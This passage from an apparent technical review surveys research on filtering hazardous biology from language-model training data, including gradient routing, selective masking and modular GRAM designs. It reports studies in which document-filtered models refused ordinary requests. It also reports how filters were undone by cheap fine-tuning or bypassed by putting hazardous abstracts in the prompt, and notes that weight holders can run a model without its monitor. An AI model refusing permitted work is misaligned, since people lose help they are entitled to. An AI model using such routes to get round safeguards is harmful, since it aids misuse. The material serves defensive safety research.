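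Researchers disagree about whether larger filtered models are harder to retrain. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The results may differ partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which makes the same amount of fine-tuning a smaller share. Roland and colleagues kept the fine-tuning fixed at about half a million tokens, and their larger models recovered less of the missing subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi deleted documents, the fine-tuning needed fell slightly with size, from 0.13 million tokens for the smallest model to 0.10 million for the largest. In the protein models, the compute needed for full recovery rose from under 0.04 × 10¹⁸ operations at 35 million parameters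 to between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost $5,000 to $8,000, which might deter a hobbyist but not a company or a government.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make the effects of filtering last longer by teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the hazardous papers, one with errors subtle enough to fool non-experts and one with obvious errors, and added these to the annealing phase. This slowed relearning slightly at best and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The team suspects that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

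All of these attacks require access to the model's weights. A developer who keeps the weights private decides who may fine-tune the model, so a filter that costs $80 to undo can still be useful. Once a developer publishes the weights, the price of retraining and the availability of the deleted text matter at least as much as the accuracy of the labels.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

A training label has no effect on what a user later types or a search tool retrieves. To test how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The team tested the models with and without the abstract. When given it, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one.

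Better labels would not change this. The filter removed facts about viruses, but the model could still read a passage and find an answer in it, a skill that it learns from every kind of text and that its users want. The problem could be worse for models designed to use supplied data. Maiwald and colleagues point out that some protein models look up related sequences before making a prediction, and that supplying viral sequences this way might get around a filter without fine-tuning.

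How much this matters depends on how much the model adds to what a person could do alone. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can search for a hazardous paper can also read it without a model. Their questions tested only whether a model could find a stated fact, which is much easier than combining several papers into a working procedure. Nobody has shown how well a filtered model would combine papers in this way. It would lack the background knowledge that papers don't explain, but a more capable model could look that up too.

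Circuit Breaking impaired the models' answers even when the abstract was in the prompt, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection across the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried. The combination failed when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. They see a benefit for closed models in a filtered model's ability to use information from its prompt, because a developer could serve everyone with the same model and give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use papers.

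### Does a model need to know a hazard to refuse it?

Some researchers object that filtering makes a model less safe, because a model that has never seen dangerous material can't recognize a dangerous request. The evidence for this comes mostly from toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two experiments from 2025, one from the *Safety Pretraining* project and one by Li and colleagues (not the team behind WMDP). Both experiments filtered out toxic or harmful text and later trained the models to behave safely. The filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested variants of a filtered model from *Safety Pretraining* and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford cite earlier findings that models trained on less toxic text are less toxic themselves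 but worse at telling whether other text is toxic.

Rathi and Radford tested whether the objection holds for knowledge. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests, then tried them on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

| Filtering method | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
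|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced by a placeholder | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens masked from the loss | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical documents deleted | Only slightly above its own rate for ordinary requests | Nearly as common as refusals of health questions |

The model that had seen no flagged medical tokens learned the rule best. Rathi and Radford attribute this to the model only having to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That shortcut doesn't work for toxicity, because insults use words that also appear in harmless sentences, so a model has to understand how the words are used. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and behavior, and it is good evidence against the general form of the objection.

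The document-filtered model often refused ordinary requests, perhaps because it had seen medical words scattered through the documents the filter kept, so medicine was neither familiar to it nor clearly unfamiliar. This is a problem for anyone relying on that evidence, because most researchers working on hazardous biology, including O'Brien and colleagues, delete documents. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no chat or refusal training, so it is unknown whether they would over-refuse in the same way.

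Unfamiliarity can support a rule such as "refuse all medical questions", but it is too crude a signal for finer distinctions within a field, which the token-filtered models made poorly. The objection is also harder to dismiss when the prompt contains the hazardous text. Rathi and Radford asked only short questions with no text attached. A filtered model that is given a dangerous protocol and asked to simplify it has the information that filtering removed, but may have too little background to see why it should refuse.

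## How much hazardous text can slip through before the model learns from it?

Nobody has found an amount of missed text that is safe for every language model. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their labels, the first few extra errors did the most damage. By contrast, a small model can see a single fact thousands of times without remembering it, though larger models need far less exposure. A model may also work out some of the removed knowledge from text that the filter correctly kept.

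### Corrupting the labels on purpose

Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped a random share of them, so that some medical tokens were labeled harmless and some harmless tokens were labeled medical. For each share, they trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters. The compute slowdown on medical text followed a power law in the error rate. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when the labels were good, but made little difference when they were already bad.

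A simple calculation shows why the curve might have this shape. If a filter misses a share m of the medical text, and the model learns as much medicine as an ordinary model would in that share of its training, the slowdown is 1 ÷ m. Raising m from 1% to 2% halves the slowdown, from 100 to 50, while raising m from 40% to 41% lowers the slowdown only from 2.5 to 2.4. Real models won't follow this rule exactly, but it helps explain how a few misses can remove most of a nearly perfect filter's advantage.

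The experiment doesn't show how good labels can get before further improvement stops mattering. Even without any flips, the classifier disagreed with 11% of the reference labels, so the curve starts there. If each label flips with probability r, then

error rate = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r

because a flip corrects a wrong label as well as spoiling a right one. Flipping a tenth of the labels therefore raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%. The curve is steepest at its left end, where the measurements stop, so a better classifier might help a great deal. But some of the 11% comes from mistakes in the reference labels, and correcting the classifier to match those would not help at all.

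The overall error rate also counts both misses and false positives. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 tokens are medical. Flipping a tenth of perfect labels would give an error rate of 10%, letting 10 medical tokens through and removing 90 harmless ones. A cautious classifier that caught every medical token and wrongly flagged 100 harmless ones would have the same error rate but no misses. A developer therefore needs to know a classifier's recall, as well as its error rate, to predict from this curve how well it will filter.

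### Which documents slip through

Flipping labels at random spreads the missed documents evenly across medicine, whereas a real classifier tends to miss whole groups of unusual documents. A model usually has to see a fact repeatedly before it remembers it, so it is more likely to learn from missed documents when they cover the same subject.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured how much repetition a model needs to learn facts. They mixed invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, into ordinary web text, then asked the trained models to complete sentences about these people. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies were 25% of its training text, and improved only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, the model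 saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. They found similar jumps when they trained models to calculate the slope between two points, so the pattern isn't limited to facts.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it lowers the total loss most. Suppose the loss on web text falls with model size M as C + A·M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. A little extra capacity then lowers that loss by about αA·M^(−α−1) per unit. Storing a fact that appears with frequency f lowers the loss by about f per unit, so the model should store it only if

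f > αA·M^(−α−1)

The frequency at which a model starts to learn a fact falls as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the easy patterns in web text and gains less from learning more of them. Gu and colleagues varied how often biographies appeared in the training data and found that this threshold fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.15, close to the 1.28 their theory predicted. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts 14 times rarer.

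This threshold and the flipped-label result, in which even a few misses mattered, seem to conflict because the two experiments measure different things. Every biography in a set usually appeared equally often, so the model learned most of them or almost none. Some medical facts are more common than others, and as a filter gets worse, the common ones probably cross the threshold first, which would produce a smooth curve. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less visible in mixed, real-world data, but to persist for individual facts.

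If so, a filter's recall matters less than how many documents stating each hazardous fact get through. Suppose a filter misses 2% of documents at random. If 10,000 documents state a fact, about 200 get through, but if only five do, the filter has a 90% chance of catching them all. An imperfect filter may therefore remove obscure knowledge better than widely published knowledge, which is encouraging for weapons filters. But if those five documents share a format that the classifier doesn't recognize, all five may get through.

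Missed hazardous text can be worse when it is concentrated on a few facts than when the same amount is spread over many. Gu and colleagues halved the number of biographies in the training text but kept their total share the same, so each remaining biography appeared twice as often. A 410-million-parameter model went from recalling almost none of the facts to recalling 37% of them.

How much a model learns from missed text also depends on the text's form. In a test with real Wikipedia biographies, the team added short entries that listed only a name, birth date and occupation. When these entries equaled 10% of the original tokens, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned 20 times as many. A missed table of results could therefore teach a model more than a much longer missed article, and counting missed documents or tokens would not capture the difference.

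### Lowering the threshold

A developer who can't build a more accurate classifier can still catch more hazardous text by lowering the score at which the classifier flags text. Rathi and Radford propose this remedy for bad labels. It removes nearly all of the hazardous text but also much of the harmless text, so the model must be large enough to learn the useful subjects from what remains.

One study tested heavier filtering by lowering the threshold of its best classifier and training models of up to 521 million parameters. At large enough sizes, models trained on more heavily filtered text came closer to the goal of knowing little about medicine and much about other subjects. But these models also did worse on every kind of text than models of the same size trained with a lighter filter.

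Rathi and Radford conclude that bad classifiers can make good filters, but this experiment used a good classifier with a low threshold. A bad classifier may give some hazardous documents very low scores, so the developer would have to discard almost everything to catch them. Lowering the threshold also assumes that large models need less text to learn useful subjects, but the same ability would help them learn from whatever hazardous text the stricter filter missed.

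### What over-removal costs

A low threshold deletes more harmless text when the filter removes whole documents than when it removes individual tokens. If a 1,000-token article about the history of a hospital contains 50 medical tokens, a document filter must either let all 50 through or delete the 950 harmless tokens with them. That is why Rathi and Radford's token filter reduced the model's knowledge of biology less for the same reduction in its knowledge of medicine.

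Even a token filter becomes wasteful if the threshold is low enough. If a fifth of the tokens were medical, a filter that removed half of all tokens would remove at least three harmless tokens for every two medical ones.

The table gives Glarou and Jaggi's numbers for the side effects, measured by how much each method raised the loss compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. The questions come from standard tests, and the last column uses web documents that the document filter would keep.

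| Model size and method | Tokens filtered out | Medical questions | Biology questions | Other questions | Kept web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 521 million, documents deleted | 20% | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| 521 million, tokens hidden | 15% | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| 1,030 million, documents deleted | 20% | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| 1,030 million, tokens hidden | 20% | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
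| 1,030 million, documents deleted and some used as negative examples | 20% | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

Deleting documents slightly improved the loss on the kept web text, probably because the model trained only on that kind of text. The loss on biology rose much more than the loss on other non-medical subjects. At both sizes, it rose roughly a third as much as the loss on medicine, whether the filter removed documents or tokens. Rathi and Radford found that, for a given effect on medicine, token filtering harms biology less than document filtering does. These results don't show that advantage, but they don't contradict it either, because Glarou and Jaggi did not adjust the two filters to have the same effect on medicine.

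Using deleted documents as negative examples gave a better trade-off. It had the largest effect on medicine, and the loss on biology rose by only about a seventh as much. It may also make up for some of the documents the classifier missed, since the model got worse at medical papers and test questions that were not among the negative examples. Glarou and Jaggi caution that this helps with missed documents only if the effect spreads to the subjects those documents cover. They did not vary the quality of their classifier, so they can't say how many missed documents the method can tolerate.

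Deleting harmless text hurts a model's performance more when a developer has plenty of compute but not enough data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied this with filters meant to improve text quality, not remove hazards. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on many repeated passes over Common Crawl samples of about 670 million to 10 billion tokens. On the smallest sample, they compared unfiltered text with five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text. For four of the five filters, the 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of eventually doing better on unfiltered text.

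Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a full 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would start to beat training on data from a standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They say filtering will still matter when compute is the bottleneck.

Their result weakens the case for a very low threshold, but it doesn't mean that hazard filters will become impractical. The mildest of the five filters removed about half the text, while O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged 8.42% of documents, so a hazard filter would probably sacrifice much less. Rathi and Radford's larger models could make up for lost text partly because they trained on more text. A developer who has already used all the good text available can't add more.

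The same experiments suggest that large models can still learn from damaged text. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words shuffled, and a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it had without them. They point out that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". A model might likewise learn which chemicals or genes belong together from a badly scanned paper that slips past a classifier. The paper would be much less useful for learning a procedure, which depends on the order of the steps.

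### A dose-response experiment with images

The most direct test of how contamination affects a model comes from image generation. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on datasets that varied in size and share of unsafe images, such as violence or nudity. They then generated 10,000 images with each version, 90% of them from prompts meant to produce unsafe results.

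| Unsafe share of training images | Size of collection | Unsafe training images, including copies | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 million | 0 | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 96,000 | 26.2% |

As with the flipped labels, the first errors mattered most. Going from 0% to 1.2% added about four percentage points to the rate of unsafe outputs, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. The effect appeared only with the adversarial prompts. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the difference.

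The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 images produced 20.6% unsafe outputs in the large collection and 26.2% in the small one. In a separate run with 0.6% unsafe images, doubling the length of training, and so the number of times the model saw them, raised the rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%. The pattern did not hold in a collection of 100,000 images, where a share of 1.2% led to 23.5% unsafe outputs. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in such a small collection.

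Filtering did not eliminate unsafe outputs. When the team rebuilt the clean collection using only images that four classifiers all labeled safe, 13.6% of outputs were still unsafe. Missed images probably don't explain this, because a majority vote of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the original clean collection as unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues think the model combines safe elements into unsafe pictures. Replacing the prompt-processing component with one trained for safety lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%.

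These percentages probably don't apply to factual knowledge in text. An image model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid can combine them into a violent picture it has never seen, but a language model can't combine ordinary biology to learn the result of an unpublished experiment. Any of thousands of violent images can also teach a model what violence looks like, while a particular fact appears only in the documents that state or imply it. The floor for facts could therefore be much lower. Even among images, contamination strongly affected nudity and sexual content, which depend on specific visual knowledge, but had no clear effect on hate or self-harm, which depend more on context.

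The finding about proportion is more likely to carry over. Gu and colleagues also found that extra passes over the same mixture barely helped a model learn facts that were too rare in it. If this holds for hazardous knowledge, adding harmless text to a corpus could reduce what a model learns from missed documents. Planted documents are a separate problem, since an attacker can choose their content and how often it appears.

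### Knowledge that a model can infer

A filter can label every document correctly and still leave enough clues for a model to infer what the filter removed. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) first tested this risk directly in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. No document identified the city, but the model could identify it as Paris and answer other questions about it. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could write down f.

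The Paris result is less alarming than it sounds because the model already knew about Paris and only had to recognize it. A model trained on filtered text would have to work out something it had never learned. The coins and functions were new to the models, but very simple. Treutlein and colleagues found this kind of inference unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

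*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) taught models facts about fictional chatbots, then trained them on examples of a chatbot's behavior without naming the chatbot. GPT-4o could use the earlier facts to infer which chatbot had produced the examples, though not for every behavior. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of doing so.

A hazardous procedure usually depends on several facts, so researchers have also tested whether models can combine facts from different documents. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), an eight-billion-parameter model learned pairs of invented facts that together answered a question. The model could answer directly when both facts had appeared in the same document, but when they came from separate documents, it failed completely unless it wrote out its reasoning. According to a post about the study, models could also combine a new fact with one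 learned in pretraining.

These results suggest that a review article could be more dangerous than the separate papers it summarizes, because it puts the relevant facts together. A developer might therefore set a lower threshold for reviews and textbooks than for papers that report a single result.

Even fairly large models struggle to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with questions about birth years and found that most models did little better than guessing. The ability began to appear only in models with eight billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, and even in those it mostly vanished when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. According to earlier research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model may retrieve the fact that connects two others and then fail to use it.

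Many current models write out their reasoning, which lets them combine facts one step at a time. Tests that forbid this probably underestimate what they could infer. Research on unlearning shows that removing a fact is not enough if related facts remain. For example, a model that has forgotten who Anna's father is can still work it out if it knows who her brother is and who her brother's father is. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore argues for a stricter standard, under which a model must be unable to infer the fact from anything it still knows.

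A pretraining filter could meet that standard only by also removing related harmless text, which would do more damage to the model's knowledge of neighboring subjects. It is unclear how far a developer should go, because the tests so far have used cities, coins, birth years and invented chatbots. They don't show whether a model can reconstruct a laboratory method from the papers that a biology filter leaves in place.

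### Do larger models need cleaner data?

Larger models can learn from rarer text, but filtering appears to work better on them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering.

The strongest evidence that larger models will learn from rarer hazardous text comes from the frequency threshold, which is how often a fact must appear in training before a model learns it. Gu and colleagues tested this on three families of published models, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, using questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database. They couldn't directly count how often each fact appeared in training, so they used visits to its Wikipedia page as a rough substitute. In all three families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular facts than smaller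 models could.

Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text. If the classifier misses the same share of documents as before, hazardous facts are as frequent in the new corpus as in the old one. But by the exponent Gu and colleagues measured, the new model can learn facts 14 times rarer, so it could learn some facts that were too rare for the old model. Even if the number of missed documents stayed the same, the facts would become ten times rarer, while the frequency needed to learn them would fall slightly further.

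In most studies that varied model size, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew. Rathi and Radford's classifier made mistakes at every size they tried, but the slowdown from filtering still grew up to 1.8 billion parameters. Friedrich and colleagues also found little change in unsafe outputs when they tripled the size of their image model.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, since a slowdown can grow even while the filtered model learns more about the hazardous subject. The models tested were also much smaller than the largest ones. Rathi and Radford's flipped-label runs ended at 521 million parameters, and they call for tests on models above seven billion to see whether the trend reverses.

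They argue that filtering would still be useful, because a model that lacks background knowledge would have to work through a dangerous problem at length in its written reasoning, which gives monitoring software more chances to notice. That would help a developer who runs the model on its own servers, but anyone with a copy of the weights could run it without the monitor.

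## How can training work when only some hazardous text is labeled?

A developer with labels for only some of the hazardous text can use them to train a classifier that labels the rest of the corpus. Even rough labels are good enough for this, at least in medicine. Alternatively, the developer can leave much of the text unlabeled and train the model so that most of what it learns from hazardous text, labeled or not, ends up in weights that the developer later deletes. This has worked in small experiments, but mostly with labels missing at random. There is little direct evidence about why it works.

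### Rough labels for a classifier

The token classifiers that Rathi and Radford trained on sentence or document labels were nearly as accurate as the one trained on finer labels. But they made slightly worse filters, and the gap grew with the size of the model trained on the filtered text.

Coarse labels probably work because their errors average out. Suppose half of the training documents are medical. "Catheter" appears almost only in medical documents, so nearly every copy of it carries the medical label. "The" appears equally often in both kinds, so only half of its copies carry that label. A simple classifier can't memorize each document, so its scores end up near these averages, close to 1 for "catheter" and close to 0.5 for "the". This may work less well for weapons knowledge, because a word such as "plasmid" appears throughout both hazardous and harmless papers, and a label on the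 whole paper doesn't show which uses of the word matter.

Averaging may also explain why Rathi and Radford's large token classifier outperformed the small model that had labeled its data, while their large document classifier did not. Each document supplied about 64 token labels but only one document label, so random errors in the token labels had more chance to cancel out. More labels would not correct a consistent error, such as the labeling model missing all hazardous text in a particular language.

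The original labels in these experiments came from models far more capable than the ones being trained. Rathi and Radford point out that such labelers become harder to find as models grow, and the developer of the most capable model may have no better model to label its data. They suggest that a model might instead use what it has learned from a few weak labels to sort the remaining text during its own training. Gradient routing is an early attempt at this.

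### How gradient routing works

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. In each block, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes the result using hundreds or thousands of units. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, controlled which of these units could learn from a given piece of text. Let a be a unit's output and m a number that depends on the text's label. The training software replaces a with

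m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The two terms add up to a, so the model's prediction stays the same. Only the first term passes a gradient back, so setting m to 0 prevents the text from changing the model through that unit.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its knowledge of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. They added extra units to some layers and, for selected tokens in labeled forest stories, reduced or reversed the updates to the original units in those layers. After training, they deleted the extra units and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories. Unlabeled forest stories had trained the whole network, as harmless stories did. Even so, the method removed more knowledge of forest stories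 than filtering the data with the same incomplete labels, though it also made the model worse at other stories.

The damage from deletion was clearer in a 700-million-parameter model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss on hazardous biology papers by 1.69 and on ordinary educational web pages by 1.94. Fine-tuning on web pages for 32 steps reversed most of that second increase. The model had apparently come to rely on the units for harmless text too, because it had not been trained to work without them.

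### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues dealt with this problem using selective gradient masking, a version of gradient routing that treats text confidently identified as harmless differently from unlabeled text. The method sets aside a few attention heads and MLP units in every block and follows a different rule for each kind of text.

| Text | What runs when the model predicts | What the text updates |
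|---|---|---|
| Labeled hazardous | The whole network | Only the set-aside weights |
| Labeled harmless | The network with the set-aside weights at zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabeled | The whole network | All weights |

After training, the developer permanently sets the set-aside weights to zero. In the experiment on removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, these were the weights of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each block.

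For labeled hazardous text, the software computes the full gradient and then discards the part that would change the other weights. Cloud and colleagues apply their mask earlier, to the signal passing back through the network. That also alters the updates to the weights still being trained, and it lets hazardous text change the weights that carry the MLP units' outputs to the next block. When Shilov and colleagues let hazardous text change those output weights in their own method, the model did better on harmless text, but the overall trade-off between keeping and removing knowledge got worse.

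The rule for harmless text trains the model to work without the weights that will later be removed. It requires labels for only part of the harmless text. Shilov and colleagues used 25% of the English stories when they removed Spanish from a bilingual model and 10% of the non-biology articles when they removed biology. Such labels should take fairly little effort to produce, since a classifier can easily recognize a bread recipe as harmless.

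In both experiments, however, the text labeled harmless was a random sample of all the harmless text. A developer who labels only obvious cases would train the model on many labeled recipes and sports reports but little labeled immunology. The model might then keep using the set-aside weights for immunology and lose some of that knowledge when the developer deletes them.

A hazardous document labeled harmless is also worse than one with no label, because it trains only the weights that the developer will keep. Developers should therefore leave a document unlabeled when they are unsure whether it is hazardous. Shilov and colleagues did not test this kind of mistake in their experiments with deliberate labeling errors, because they put every missed Spanish story in the unlabeled group and kept the harmless group entirely English.

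Strict separation also weakens the full model that a developer might offer to vetted users. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model's compute ratio on biology was about 0.15, so an ordinary model could have learned as much biology with 15% of the compute. Shilov and colleagues raised this ratio to 0.70 by setting aside more units and letting biology update some of the shared weights, but the ratio after deletion also rose, from 0.01 to 0.12. A developer who wants both a capable full model and a thoroughly restricted public one has to compromise.

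### Separate modules for separate subjects

Roland and colleagues built this compromise into a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each block keeps a large MLP, called the core, and gains one small MLP, or module, for each restricted subject. The block's MLP layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are switched on:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if the corresponding part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch on any combination of modules after training, which gives 16 versions of the model.

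When the model trains on text labeled as virology, the core and the virology module both run. The text always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared weights only some of the time, with a probability that Roland and colleagues set at 50% in the main experiment. When the model trains on ordinary text, the core usually runs alone, but in a fifth of the batches a randomly chosen module runs with it and is also updated. This trains the core to work both with and without modules.

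The chance that restricted text updates the core has a large effect. The table lists compute ratios from an experiment on children's stories, where some topics stood in for restricted subjects.

| Method | Ordinary stories | Restricted topics switched on | Restricted topics switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, core never updated by restricted text | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| GRAM, core updated 30% of the time | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
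| GRAM, core always updated | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| Separate models trained on filtered text | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

More sharing improves the model on every kind of story, including those it is supposed to forget. At 30%, GRAM closely matches the separately trained models.

To handle unlabeled text, training only has to add a rule that the core and every module run and learn from it. Roland and colleagues tested this with a 400-million-parameter model after removing the labels from half of its training data. To get good results, they had to shrink each module from 10% to 1.25% of an ordinary MLP's size, and the core to 95%. With the modules off, the compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a filter using the same labels.

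GRAM also needs labels on harmless text, although it has no separate category for such text. In this test, half of the ordinary text had labels, and the core trained alone on four fifths of that half, or about 40% of all ordinary text. That is a larger share than in either of Shilov and colleagues' main experiments.

Roland and colleagues tested partial labeling only with all four modules off, so their results don't show whether unlabeled cybersecurity papers mainly trained the cybersecurity module or another one, such as the virology module. Training the wrong module wouldn't matter for a public model with every module off, but a hospital that received the virology module could get hacking knowledge along with it.

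The software also has to keep the updates separate. Training programs often add up the gradients from several small batches before changing the weights, which can mix ordinary text into a module's update. In a test with a 200-million-parameter model, preventing this raised the compute ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 on subjects the model was meant to keep and barely changed it on removed subjects. AdamW, the optimizer used in this work, can also change a weight whose current gradient is zero, because it keeps a running average of past gradients. Like Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues gave each group of weights its own optimizer.

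### Why unlabeled text might train the set-aside part

All of these methods let unlabeled hazardous text update the weights that the developer will keep, and rely on absorption to make those updates small or harmless. To explain absorption, Cloud and colleagues proposed that labeled text first creates useful features in the set-aside part of the model, which then help the model predict related unlabeled text. Because the model already predicts that text fairly well, training does less to build the same features elsewhere.

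A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose an unlabeled page about a virus contains a sentence that could continue with either of two words, and only one is right. Let k be the score that the kept weights give the right word, and s the score from the set-aside weights. The model gives the right word the probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(k + s))

The loss is −log p, and its gradient pushes both scores up with a strength of 1 − p. If the kept weights contain no information about the subject, k is 0.

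| When the model reads the page | s | Probability of the right word | Loss | Push on the kept weights' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any labeled virology | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| After labeled virology has trained the set-aside weights | 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the second case, training on the page changes the kept weights about a tenth as much. When the developer deletes the set-aside weights, this removes most of what the model had learned about the sentence.

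Real networks may add a second effect. A weight's update also depends on the activity of the units it connects while the model processes the text. If training on labeled papers has created set-aside units that respond strongly to virology, another virology page should change the weights around those units more than other weights.

The example assumes that labeled text has already taught the model what the page contains. If the page states a fact that appears in no labeled document, s may be close to 0, and the kept weights then get nearly the full update. The second effect might still send much of the new fact to the set-aside part. The experiments mostly measured average loss over a whole subject, which doesn't distinguish new facts from familiar ones. This is a serious gap for weapons knowledge, because the most dangerous unlabeled document may be the only one that describes a particular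 method.

### How strong is the evidence for absorption?

The early evidence comes from experiments in which narrow labels had broad effects. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and, whenever the next word was "California", limited learning in most layers to one of the numbers that each block passes to the next. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not labeled those words. In the virology experiment, they deleted part of the model, repaired the damage, and then retrained the model on two hazardous papers. Its loss on such papers remained 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on web pages. The increase on hazardous papers was still 0.17 when they excluded the 20 labeled words, so the effect extended beyond those words.

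By comparison, a design called DEMix runs only one module at a time in each layer. Unlabeled forest stories went through the module for ordinary stories, so the forest module could neither help predict them nor learn from them. Removing the forest module failed whenever any labels were missing. This fits Cloud and colleagues' explanation that the set-aside part must run on unlabeled text before it can absorb anything.

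Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of their bilingual model. They gave the trained model new stories in English and Spanish with all the masks off, as if the stories were unlabeled. They then divided the size of the gradient in each part of the network by the size of that part's weights. By this measure, Spanish stories mainly updated the set-aside part, and English stories mainly updated the rest. Spanish stories also updated the set-aside part much more strongly than English stories did.

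The measurement used a model trained with perfect labels, so it shows how a fully specialized network responds to new text, but not whether a network specializes when many labels are missing. It also doesn't cover the start of training, when the set-aside part hasn't learned anything yet and unlabeled text might teach the kept weights much more.

Dividing the gradients by the size of the weights can also hide a large update to the kept part. Suppose the kept weights have a combined size of 6 and the set-aside weights a size of 1. If the relative gradients are 0.01 and 0.02, the set-aside part appears to receive twice as much gradient as the kept part. But the actual gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, so the kept part receives three times as much.

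The kept weights also received updates of similar size from both languages, with English only slightly ahead. Yet the model was poor at Spanish after deletion, when the kept weights should have learned a good deal of it if update size alone determined learning. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, and leave this for future work.

The loss after deletion is more direct evidence. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label, and the model learned as much from them as an ordinary model would from about 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. The true leakage may be somewhat higher, because deleting weights can make a model give some words unrealistically low probabilities, which exaggerates how much it has forgotten. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results by adjusting the score of each word in the vocabulary, but they did not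 correct the leakage measurements.

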